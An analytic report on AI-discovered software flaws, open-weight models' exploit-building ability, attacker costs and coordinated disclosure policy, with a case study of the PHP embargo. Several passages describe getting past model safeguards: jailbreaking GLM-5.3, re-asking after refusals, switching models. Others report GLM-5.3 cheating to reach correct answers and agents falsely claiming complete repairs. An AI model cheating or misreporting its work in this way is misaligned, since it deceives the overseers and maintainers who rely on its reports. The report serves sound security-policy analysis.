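A HAWK private key is a secret description of a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry of the lattice could reduce the search for the key to a much smaller problem. They had no such symmetry for HAWK, but Mythos Preview found a way to compute one from the public key. According to Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, this lowers the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$, and to break HAWK-1024 from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$. Both are still impractical to attack, but they are far weaker than their designers had believed.

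Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The paper by Straznickas and Weis sets out each step with proofs, for every key size, and identifies mathematical settings in which the attack would not work. Anthropic also released working code, which The Hacker News (2026) found accepts only HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a practice target, and recovers a key in under four hours on a large server. Limiting the code to HAWK-256 withheld very little, because the paper explains the general method and running it on the larger versions would take too much computation.

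The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day. They could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its parameters, but that would have made it uncompetitive. Publishing the attack exposed no users and may have kept NIST from adopting a weak standard. Withdrawal was quick because nobody had to replace anything, whereas replacing elliptic curves will take years. HAWK is therefore not a precedent for publishing attacks on ciphers already in use. Publication also let others build on the result immediately. By October, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) was discussing whether a different technique might also recover HAWK keys.

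HAWK is better evidence than ECDSA.Fail of what agents can rediscover. Cryptography Engineering (2026), cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Schrottenloher's reconstruction similarly applied a published idea to a related problem. An agent that can find the HAWK attack in 60 hours might also have worked out Google's circuits, although nobody appears to have tested that. The $100,000 is the cost of one success, so an attacker who doesn't know in advance which schemes are weak should expect to spend more.

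People could check the HAWK attack easily because it produces a key that works. Anthropic's other main result, a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, was harder to confirm. It would need about $2^{105}$ chosen messages, so nobody can run it in full. Two researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident in the attack, which the model had devised in a week. Google could prove its claim without revealing the circuit because a program could test the circuit directly. There is no such simple test for a method that nobody can run, so outside experts would normally have to read the method before trusting it.

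Anthropic has not decided what it would do if a model found a practical attack on a cipher that people depend on. It says researchers, governments and industry need to work out an answer.

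## Which attackers can regenerate an attack

Anthropic's attack on HAWK cost $100,000, but few attackers could have found it for that amount, because hardly anyone outside the company had access to the model that did. The cost of regenerating an attack varies between attackers. Each needs access to a capable model, computing power, a way past any safeguards, the skill to direct an agent and a way to check that the attack works. An attacker who lacks one of these may fail even if the others become easy to get.

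### The parts of the cost

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview can. It has 320 billion parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of four 80-gigabyte data-centre processors.

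An attacker without such hardware can rent it or pay Z.ai to run the model. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the smaller Flash version assembled a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Failed attempts can raise the cost considerably. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) describes a larger comparison in which the full model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. If attempts at $20.40 succeeded at that rate, each exploit would cost about $167.

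Safeguards barely hinder attackers who use open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with other open-weight models. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers just asked again a few times. Copies of GLM-5.3 without safeguards already circulate online. Closed models resist better, but an attacker can often switch to another model, as Madhavapeddy did when Claude Fable refused to look for the cohttp flaw.

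Skill is harder to acquire than a model that can be downloaded. UK AISI also tests whether models can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether such stalls happen because models are weak at hacking or because they struggle to sustain a long task. Either way, an experienced operator might get the agent moving again, but a novice probably couldn't. Unlike the simulation, real networks can also have defenders who respond to an intrusion.

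An attacker also has to be able to tell whether an agent has succeeded. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in the original CyberGym experiments, 759 crashes yielded nine confirmed new vulnerabilities after people sorted through them. Agents can also mislead their operators. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating to reach correct answers.

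An attack's purpose determines how much testing it needs. A criminal who wants to take over any of Snapbarn's few thousand galleries can send the malicious picture to all of them and count the successes. A spy who needs one particular gallery and must not be noticed has to test the attack first on a close copy of that gallery's server.

### A state agency, a criminal group and an unskilled individual

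The table is a rough comparison of what three kinds of attacker can usually manage.

| | State agency | Criminal group | Unskilled individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Any open-weight model, perhaps one of its own | Any open-weight model | Hosted models and small downloaded ones |
| Computing power | Owns it | Rents it when the target is valuable enough | Tens or hundreds of dollars' worth |
| Safeguards | Retrains the model | Downloads a copy without them | Downloads a copy without them |
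| Skill | Employs specialists | Has some and hires more | Relies on the agent |
| Checking | Rebuilds the target's systems | Tries the attack on many live targets | Often can't tell why an attack failed |

Skilled attackers already use agents much as software teams do. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes people who manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in, and cites two Anthropic reports of such work, one on an espionage campaign. Those attackers used a closed model, whose developer could watch them and cut them off, but nobody can do that to an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately.

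Saxe also argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, which has its own brokers of stolen access, payment systems and markets for attack tools. This fits VulnCheck's figures, in which attacks grew far more slowly than the number of known flaws. If criminals are not short of exploits, withholding one more may not reduce their attacks by much, though it can still protect users of the program it targets.

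There is less evidence about novices. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, says that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is very weak evidence about spies, because they try to stay hidden and investigators can't normally tell from an exploit which model wrote it. It is better evidence about novices, who tend to be careless and would probably have drawn attention by now if the model had made thousands of them dangerous.

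A state agency therefore loses least when a finder withholds an ordinary exploit, because it can search for the flaw itself and may already have it. Withholding matters more to the agency when the method is new and hard to find, since money and staff don't guarantee an idea. A criminal group loses some time and, if the program is little known, perhaps its only reason to look there. An unskilled individual loses the most, because a finished exploit would replace the skill they lack and much of the checking.

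Suppose that state agencies would do 20 per cent of the potential harm from a flaw, criminal groups 60 per cent and individuals 20 per cent. They would need two days, 20 days and two years on average to produce the exploit themselves. By the earlier formula, withholding it for 90 days averts about 29 days' worth of harm:

| | Share of harm | Average time to regenerate | Contribution to harm averted |
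|---|---|---|---|
| State agencies | 20% | 2 days | 0.4 days |
| Criminal groups | 60% | 20 days | 11.9 days |
| Individuals | 20% | 2 years | 16.9 days |

More than half the benefit comes from the individuals, although they account for only a fifth of the potential harm. The benefit depends on the criminals keeping the exploit to themselves. If they sold it to the individuals as soon as they had it, the total benefit would fall to about 16 days.

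### If a $100,000 attack gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If the price of an attack fell at the same rate, one that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. Many criminal groups could afford $7,700, and many individuals could afford $590.

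*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a slower decline in prices, of five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. An attack that only the newest models can produce may be at the start of this decline. The last row of the table assumes that the decline slows steadily from the first rate to the second.

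| Fall in price per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 10-fold | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 13-fold | $7,700 | $590 |
| 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold | $2,700 | $290 |

All of these rates could be wrong for attacks. Roodman and Bye use benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. UK AISI has prices for security tasks, but the differences between models vary widely. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, cost $15.17. That 2.5-fold difference is close to what a 13-fold annual fall would produce in four months. But DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents where Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, cost $12.50, a 45-fold difference. These tasks were easy for the models, so their prices are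 a poor guide to the price of an attack that a model can only just manage.

Part of the fall may also be temporary. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for some of the decline. Another commenter noted that finished work needs retries, checks and someone to approve it, and expected those costs to fall more slowly. Suppose an attack needs $100,000 of model use and $20,000 of an expert's time. After two years at the 13-fold rate, the model use costs $590 but the expert still costs $20,000. The total has fallen less than sixfold, and an individual still can't afford it.

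Prices are falling for defenders too, so they may find and fix the flaw before the attack becomes cheap. But some attacks have no fix. Someone who withholds one of these because it costs $100,000 to reproduce can expect the price to deter criminals for perhaps a year or two, unless the attack also needs scarce expertise.

### How long restricted access lasts

AI companies can make attacks harder to regenerate by limiting who may use their strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

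Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. In the comparison that Blanco describes, GLM-5.3 produced 50 exploits and Mythos Preview produced 56. By that measure, anyone could download a roughly equivalent model about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, slightly less than the 24-week (168-day) head start that worked best in Landolt and colleagues' main simulation.

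Government evaluators had measured similar gaps for the previous generation. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. By July another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had overtaken GLM-5.2 at building exploits, according to NIST.

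The evaluators disagree more about GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's combined index of security benchmarks. Counting back from August, that puts it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. So GLM-5.3 may nearly match Mythos Preview at building exploits while being weaker at other security work. The comparison on building exploits matters more for someone deciding whether to withhold an exploit.

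The head start is also shorter for flaws that defenders find later. If a defender found a flaw with Mythos Preview on 8 April, attackers had to wait almost five months for a public model of similar ability, but only about four weeks if the defender found it on 1 August. Nobody knew at the time how long the wait would be, so a finder can't safely set an embargo by assuming that a restricted model will remain ahead.

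Defenders used only part of the time they had. By Garrity's count, fewer than a tenth of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer after almost five months. By then, an equivalent public model had made it easier for attackers to find the rest.

Some critics doubt that restriction protected much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often more cheaply. Z.ai later reported using GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Comparing these with Anthropic's list would show how many of the flaws Anthropic was keeping private were really secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models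 improve but gives no rate.

Z.ai objects that restriction is unfair. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Z.ai profits from this argument, just as Anthropic profits from warnings about its competitor, but the complaint has some merit. Attackers may use GLM-5.3 against a volunteer who maintains a small library and has never heard of a vetting programme. Anthropic lets open-source maintainers and other security professionals apply for looser safeguards, but this helps only those who know they can apply.

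Restriction is most useful when maintainers can repair a flaw within the few months that the restriction lasts. If an attack targets a cipher that will take years to replace, restriction only delays the danger.

### AI attackers and defenders on nonpublic flaws

Public benchmarks can exaggerate what agents do unaided, because a model may have seen the flaw, the exploit or the fix during training. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* by using five pieces of software whose flaws had no public advisories or fixes. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth was a protocol variant they had built for the study.

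Seven AI systems tried to attack and repair each piece of software, with up to three hours per task. Fixed programs, not other language models, scored each attempt from 0 to 1. A repair earned credit only if the software still worked. The table gives each system's average.

| System | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
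| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, for approved security users | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

An attacker limited to downloadable models would have been at almost no disadvantage on these tasks. GLM-5.3 was also the best at repair, which supports Z.ai's claim that defenders gain from open weights. The low attack scores of OpenAI's systems are harder to interpret because each score reflects the model's tools and settings, and perhaps its safeguards, as well as its ability.

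Attacks scored higher than repairs in three of the five environments and lower in the other two. The widest gap was in an environment where attacks averaged 0.60 and repairs 0.08. Attacks averaged 0.16 higher overall, but the two scores measure different things, and the researchers chose software they knew well. With only five environments, the average difference could easily change sign in another sample.

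Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 memory flaws that were already public. They counted an attack as successful if it reproduced visible signs of the flaw, which is easier than taking control of a machine.

| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 40 fewer attacks than GPT-5.5 but made almost as many repairs. It appears to give defenders an advantage only because it was worse at attacking. A newer model can therefore improve both attack and repair results and still shift the balance towards attackers.

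A smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol tested whether hints about where to look in the code helped. The hints improved one of nine repairs and left the other eight unchanged. Of seven attacks, one improved, two got worse and four stayed the same. This sample is too small to show that such hints are safe to publish.

The repairs often failed when an attacker kept trying. In each of 117 rounds, a defending agent changed the code, and an attacking agent read the change and responded. The attacker won 115 rounds. That figure makes repair look worse than it is, because the attacker also won whenever the new code failed to build or broke a normal function, and the rounds were not independent. In a separate check that is easier to interpret, another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 tests (18 per cent) after a defender had stopped the original one, although some tests were of unfinished repairs.

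The defending agents also often misjudged their own repairs. On nonpublic software, agents reported a complete repair in 12 cases where the score was known, and nine of those repairs had earned less than full marks. An attacker whose agent wrongly reports success usually finds out at the next attempt and can try again, but a maintainer who believes a false report of a complete repair may release the fix and announce the flaw while every user is still exposed.

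## Shorter embargoes and the capacity to repair

If attackers find flaws sooner, a long embargo protects users less, so the obvious response is to shorten it. Project Zero announced shorter deadlines on 13 November 2026, and Anthropic followed three days later. Both policies depend on maintainers repairing flaws much faster than most do now.

### The November policies

Under its new "Full X" rule, Project Zero will publish a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, and X will fall from 90 to 30 by January 2028. The rule drops the old 30-day wait after a fix. Silvanovich argues that this wait can give users a "false sense of secrecy" now that attackers can work from the patch.

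The rule also removes the 14-day grace period and most negotiation. Project Zero often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed, which became unmanageable as its reports multiplied. It will still say publicly when a fix is missing, but a missing fix will no longer change the date.

In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic argues that the 90-day norm assumed that repairs move at human speed and that nobody else would soon find the same flaw. Anthropic thinks these assumptions no longer hold, because models can help write fixes and because it is seeing more rediscovery.

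| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Days from report to publication | 90 now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 90 now; from 1 January 2027, 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others |
| More time on request | No | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
| Full details after an early fix | On the original deadline | Usually 30 days after the patch |
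| Flaws already under attack | Separate Google policy | 7 days, or 14 if the maintainer is working on a fix |
| No reply from the maintainer | Same deadline | Outside coordinator after 15 days, same deadline |

The two policies differ most once a patch exists. If a vendor fixes a serious flaw on day 25, Project Zero would publish everything five days later under its 2028 rule, while Anthropic would normally hold back the full details until day 55. Agents' success at working from patches partly supports Project Zero's shorter delay. But in the tests on compiled programs, agents triggered most of the memory flaws but turned few into working attacks, so another month without full details still hinders weaker attackers.

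Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its deadline. In November, some of its reports of serious flaws were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. A fixed date enforced automatically avoids this problem, and Project Zero wanted a policy that both it and vendors could automate.

### Severity and the vendors' objections

Project Zero sets one deadline for every flaw because severity doesn't affect how soon attackers will find a flaw. Anthropic gives maintainers less time for serious flaws. If severity changes only the harm an attack does, Project Zero has the better argument, but a deadline also influences which flaws people repair first.

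Suppose a maintainer can fix one flaw a week and receives four serious and four minor ones on the same day. Fixing the serious ones first takes 28 days, which is within Anthropic's 30-day deadline. A single deadline for all eight would give the maintainer no reason to choose that order. But if the maintainer misses Anthropic's deadline, the most dangerous flaws become public first.

It also gives maintainers a reason to dispute the severity rating. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who disagrees with Claude can gain 15 days. Project Zero largely avoids such disputes by publishing only flaws it already considers substantial.

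Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports most often. They mainly objected that an immediate cut to the deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that strict deadlines would make vendors prioritize Project Zero's reports over more severe ones from other people, and that vendors who couldn't meet a deadline might stop trying.

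The gradual timetable is a reasonable answer to the first and last of these, provided vendors use the time. It does nothing about the second, which gets worse as the deadline gets shorter. Vendors met the 90-day deadline for 95.5 per cent of flaws, and a sharp fall in that share after February 2027 would be some evidence that the pace was too fast.

### How many reported flaws get repaired

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about 12 per cent.

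| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after confirmation | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the project releases a fix after receiving the report, even if few users have installed it. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers released without telling anyone. The total of 5,087 probably includes some false alarms, since no outside firm checked 63 per cent of the reports before they went out. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the reports they checked, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

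Some of the delay occurs before maintainers hear anything. Fewer than a third of the confirmed findings had reached them, and Anthropic attributes this to limited capacity.

Recent reports also lower the share of flaws patched, because maintainers have had little time to act on them. In late August, the ledger that Garrity examined listed about 2,300 flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. If that list was complete, more than half of the November reports were less than ten weeks old. Even if all 629 patches were for older flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 27 per cent of them. Over the same ten weeks, Anthropic sent roughly 2,800 new reports, and its count of patches rose by about 210.

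Garrity criticised the quality of the August data. The dashboard listed 421 patched findings and the ledger 202, and one of Anthropic's lists had 70 CVE entries while another had 82. Anthropic had added entries in two bulk updates, so their dates did not show when the public could first see them. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4 per cent of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

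The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they seem because, according to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details or learns that the flaw was already known. Garrity's doubts about the bookkeeping are better supported. Three of Anthropic's totals fell in November, mostly because it discovered that many of its reports duplicated each other, whereas the August ledger had marked only two duplicates.

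### The PHP embargo

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by WordPress and many other websites, show what a long embargo can achieve and how it can fail. Both could let an outsider run code on a web server, which is called remote code execution (RCE).

A PHP developer had noticed signs of one of them in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). If a request ran out of memory at a critical point, PHP could keep data it had not finished setting up and later use it as if it were complete. Nobody knew how to exploit this. The security team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, allowing other attacks or requiring changes to many outside extensions. The team needed consensus and couldn't reach it, so the work stalled repeatedly over months. The Foundation calls this a "structural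 failure".

The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to exploit the problem, and reported it on 11 August 2026. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both flaws and sent its first report on 24 August. The repair then became the top priority for everyone who worked on security at the Foundation, and they planned to release it on 22 October.

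The embargo held for almost ten weeks, until the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online on 20 October. Technical details also leaked, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026), and the security company watchTowr reproduced one of the flaws before the fix was out. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that PHP brought the release forward to 21 October.

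Some attackers may have known about the flaw earlier. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers spread and four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). So the attacker may have found the flaw independently or learned of it from an earlier leak.

The damage before the release is unclear. Hosting companies reported attacks early on 21 October, but the Foundation had not found a working exploit when it released the fixes. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Huntress, another security company, had seen no attacks on its partners by about then. It also cites a SentinelOne warning that attackers could steal passwords from PHP's memory without running any code, which is harder to detect. *PHP2Shell Exploitation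 Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass attacks did not begin until shortly after the patches came out.

On this evidence, the embargo probably prevented a lot of harm. It held off mass attacks on unpatched servers for more than two months, even though three groups had found the problem within two weeks and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights during the embargo. The public knows little about any quiet attacks in that period.

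The October patches were also incomplete. According to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026), someone publicly disclosed another critical PHP flaw two days after their release. That flaw was still unpatched on the morning of 19 November. Later that day, PHP released patches for seven critical flaws, including one that its October fix had only partly repaired (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

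### OpenAI's five stages and Red Hat's case for trust

OpenAI turned the PHP response into a general plan for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, and AI models look for ways around it.
2. Affected organisations get private notice. A Linux distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, for example, while a security company writes rules to block the attack.
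3. The group informs governments. For PHP, these included the White House and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install the fix.

Maintainers decide which organisations learn about a flaw early, based on each one's role in protecting others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Some recipients get only signs of an attack to look for in their logs, while others get a working exploit. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, a public patch exposes it or the repair stalls.

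The plan sets no maximum length for an embargo, and OpenAI is asking maintainers and operators how long one should last and how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks. If each organisation had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, telling 50 of them would carry about a 40 per cent chance of a leak, and telling 200 would raise it to about 87 per cent. A large group therefore needs to learn about the flaw late or receive very few details.

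Red Hat, which distributes its own version of Linux, also wants to keep disclosure private and cooperative. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI "cannot trump the need" for a process driven by people and trust. The PHP case supports Fox's position because companies could prepare protections only if people who knew about the flaws told them privately.

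Trust also affects whether people report flaws. A vendor of AI security tools wrote on the oss-security mailing list that it would not have reported a serious flaw to the OpenStack cloud software project if it had known the project would make it public. Under the Linux kernel's rule for flaws found with AI, such a reporter might stay silent or sell the flaw.

But outsiders can still find the flaw even if everyone in the embargo keeps it secret. Distributors like Red Hat also benefit from hearing early, while small hosting companies outside the group learn of the flaw when attackers do. An embargo based on trust is easier to justify if it has an end date that its members can't keep postponing.

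### When a deadline speeds repair

Suppose a vendor would take 70 days to fix a flaw at its own pace, about as long as PHP took, and the finder threatens to publish on day 30. If the threat works, the vendor has a fix ready by then. If it fails, attackers have the details for 40 days before users get a fix. The table shows the earlier model's results in days' worth of harm, assuming that users install the fix immediately.

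| Average time to rediscovery | No deadline, fixed on day 70 | Deadline works, fixed on day 30 | Deadline fails, fixed on day 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.7 | 0.1 | 40.1 |
| 30 days | 42.9 | 11.0 | 51.0 |
| Ten days | 60.0 | 20.5 | 60.5 |

If rediscovery takes ten years, the deadline reduces expected harm only if it has about a 99 per cent chance of working. If rediscovery takes 30 days, a 20 per cent chance is enough, and if it takes ten days, a 1 per cent chance is enough. This is the strongest argument for the November policies, since publishing an unfixed flaw adds little harm if attackers would soon have found it anyway.

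The argument is much weaker if publication brings in many more attackers. Suppose attackers who find the flaw privately do a quarter as much harm as all those who would use it once published. The deadline then needs an 80 per cent chance of working when rediscovery takes 30 days, and 75 per cent when it takes ten. The PHP attacks fit this assumption better, because there were few known attempts before the release and many after it.

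Whether a deadline works depends on why the repair is late. In 2024 and 2025, PHP's developers couldn't choose between several possible fixes, so an outside deadline might have forced a decision. After August 2026 they were working full time, and eventually through weekends. A 30-day deadline would have made the flaws public on 10 September, 41 days before the fix. Anthropic's policy allows more time for exceptionally complex repairs, probably including this one. Project Zero's new rule has no such general exception.

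The same problem could arise on a much larger scale. Anthropic's November figures include 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch. If Anthropic published all of them and attackers exploited them at VulnCheck's overall rate for 2025, which was 1 per cent, they would exploit about 45. They would probably exploit more, because a known flaw without a patch is an easier target. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, so they may not apply to some of the 3,225 that Anthropic reported directly.

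### Hardware, infrastructure and volunteers

Some users can't install a fix within 30 days even if the vendor writes one immediately. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable with the vendor for critical infrastructure and other hard-to-update software, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Project Zero will still make rare exceptions like those for Spectre and Meltdown. But Silvanovich urges hardware makers to plan for sudden disclosure, since defenders may not be the first to find a flaw.

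That is sound advice, but it doesn't make the equipment easier to repair. If a power company can change its control systems only during a yearly shutdown, publishing on day 30 instead of day 90 makes little difference to when it installs the fix, but gives attackers the details 60 days sooner. For such systems, a deadline is more useful for getting temporary protection in place than for demanding a finished repair.

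Volunteers, by contrast, may be able to write a fix but have no time to do it. Daubois's *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) explains that PHP's security depends on a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. Between July and October, the security team published 15 CVE entries and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that when PHP moved its emergency release forward, a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the installable packages. *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (PHP Architect, 2026) adds that Daniel Scherzer, whom the Foundation had hired the month before, submitted the changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours' sleep.

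A shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more hours to work, but finders can reduce the work. Anthropic says it includes a patch or temporary protection with a report where possible, and tries to agree on a pace before sending a project many findings. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pairs maintainers with security engineers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme produced 64 proposed code changes for 19 projects in its first week. When maintainers already want to fix flaws, this kind of help is more likely than a deadline to speed up repairs, although someone still has to review the changes.

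Users' capacity to install fixes is also limited. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that organisations had disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. *Bugmageddon?* also cites outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations as a sign that rushed patches are breaking systems. If so, users have a good reason to test patches before installing them, which lengthens the patch gap. InfoQ reports that on the day of the PHP release, operators were working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had installed it.

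### Protection without a patch

Users can sometimes block an attack before they have a fix. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, deployed firewall rules against the known PHP attacks. These rules reject requests that look like the attacks. A company can apply them to all its customers within hours, including those who never update PHP. Vendors can also switch off the vulnerable part of a program until a fix is ready, and Silvanovich expects more of them to do so.

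In the deadline example, attackers had 40 days to exploit a published, unfixed flaw when the threat failed. Filters that stopped 80 per cent of the attacks would cut the harm to what attackers would do in eight days without filters. Temporary protection can therefore make a short deadline much safer if it is ready before publication.

A filter blocks only the attacks its developers anticipated and protects only the traffic that passes through it. According to PHP's advisory, users needed the new versions to fix the flaws completely. PHP 8.1 and earlier no longer get regular updates, although the security team supplied basic fixes for three of those versions. Someone running an even older version might have to rely on filters or stop the attack by taking the site offline, which also makes it unavailable to its users. PHP Architect reports that European governments did begin taking servers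 offline.

OpenAI is also asking whether governments or operators should take the more drastic step of exploiting a flaw to repair a system that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. It imagines permanent scanning of the whole internet that either warns owners or repairs their systems. This could reach abandoned servers that nobody will fix, whatever the deadline. But a faulty repair could break many systems at once, and anyone who took over the scanner would have access to every vulnerable machine it could reach.

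### Legal reporting deadlines

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. This duty began on 11 September 2026. Under Article 14, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

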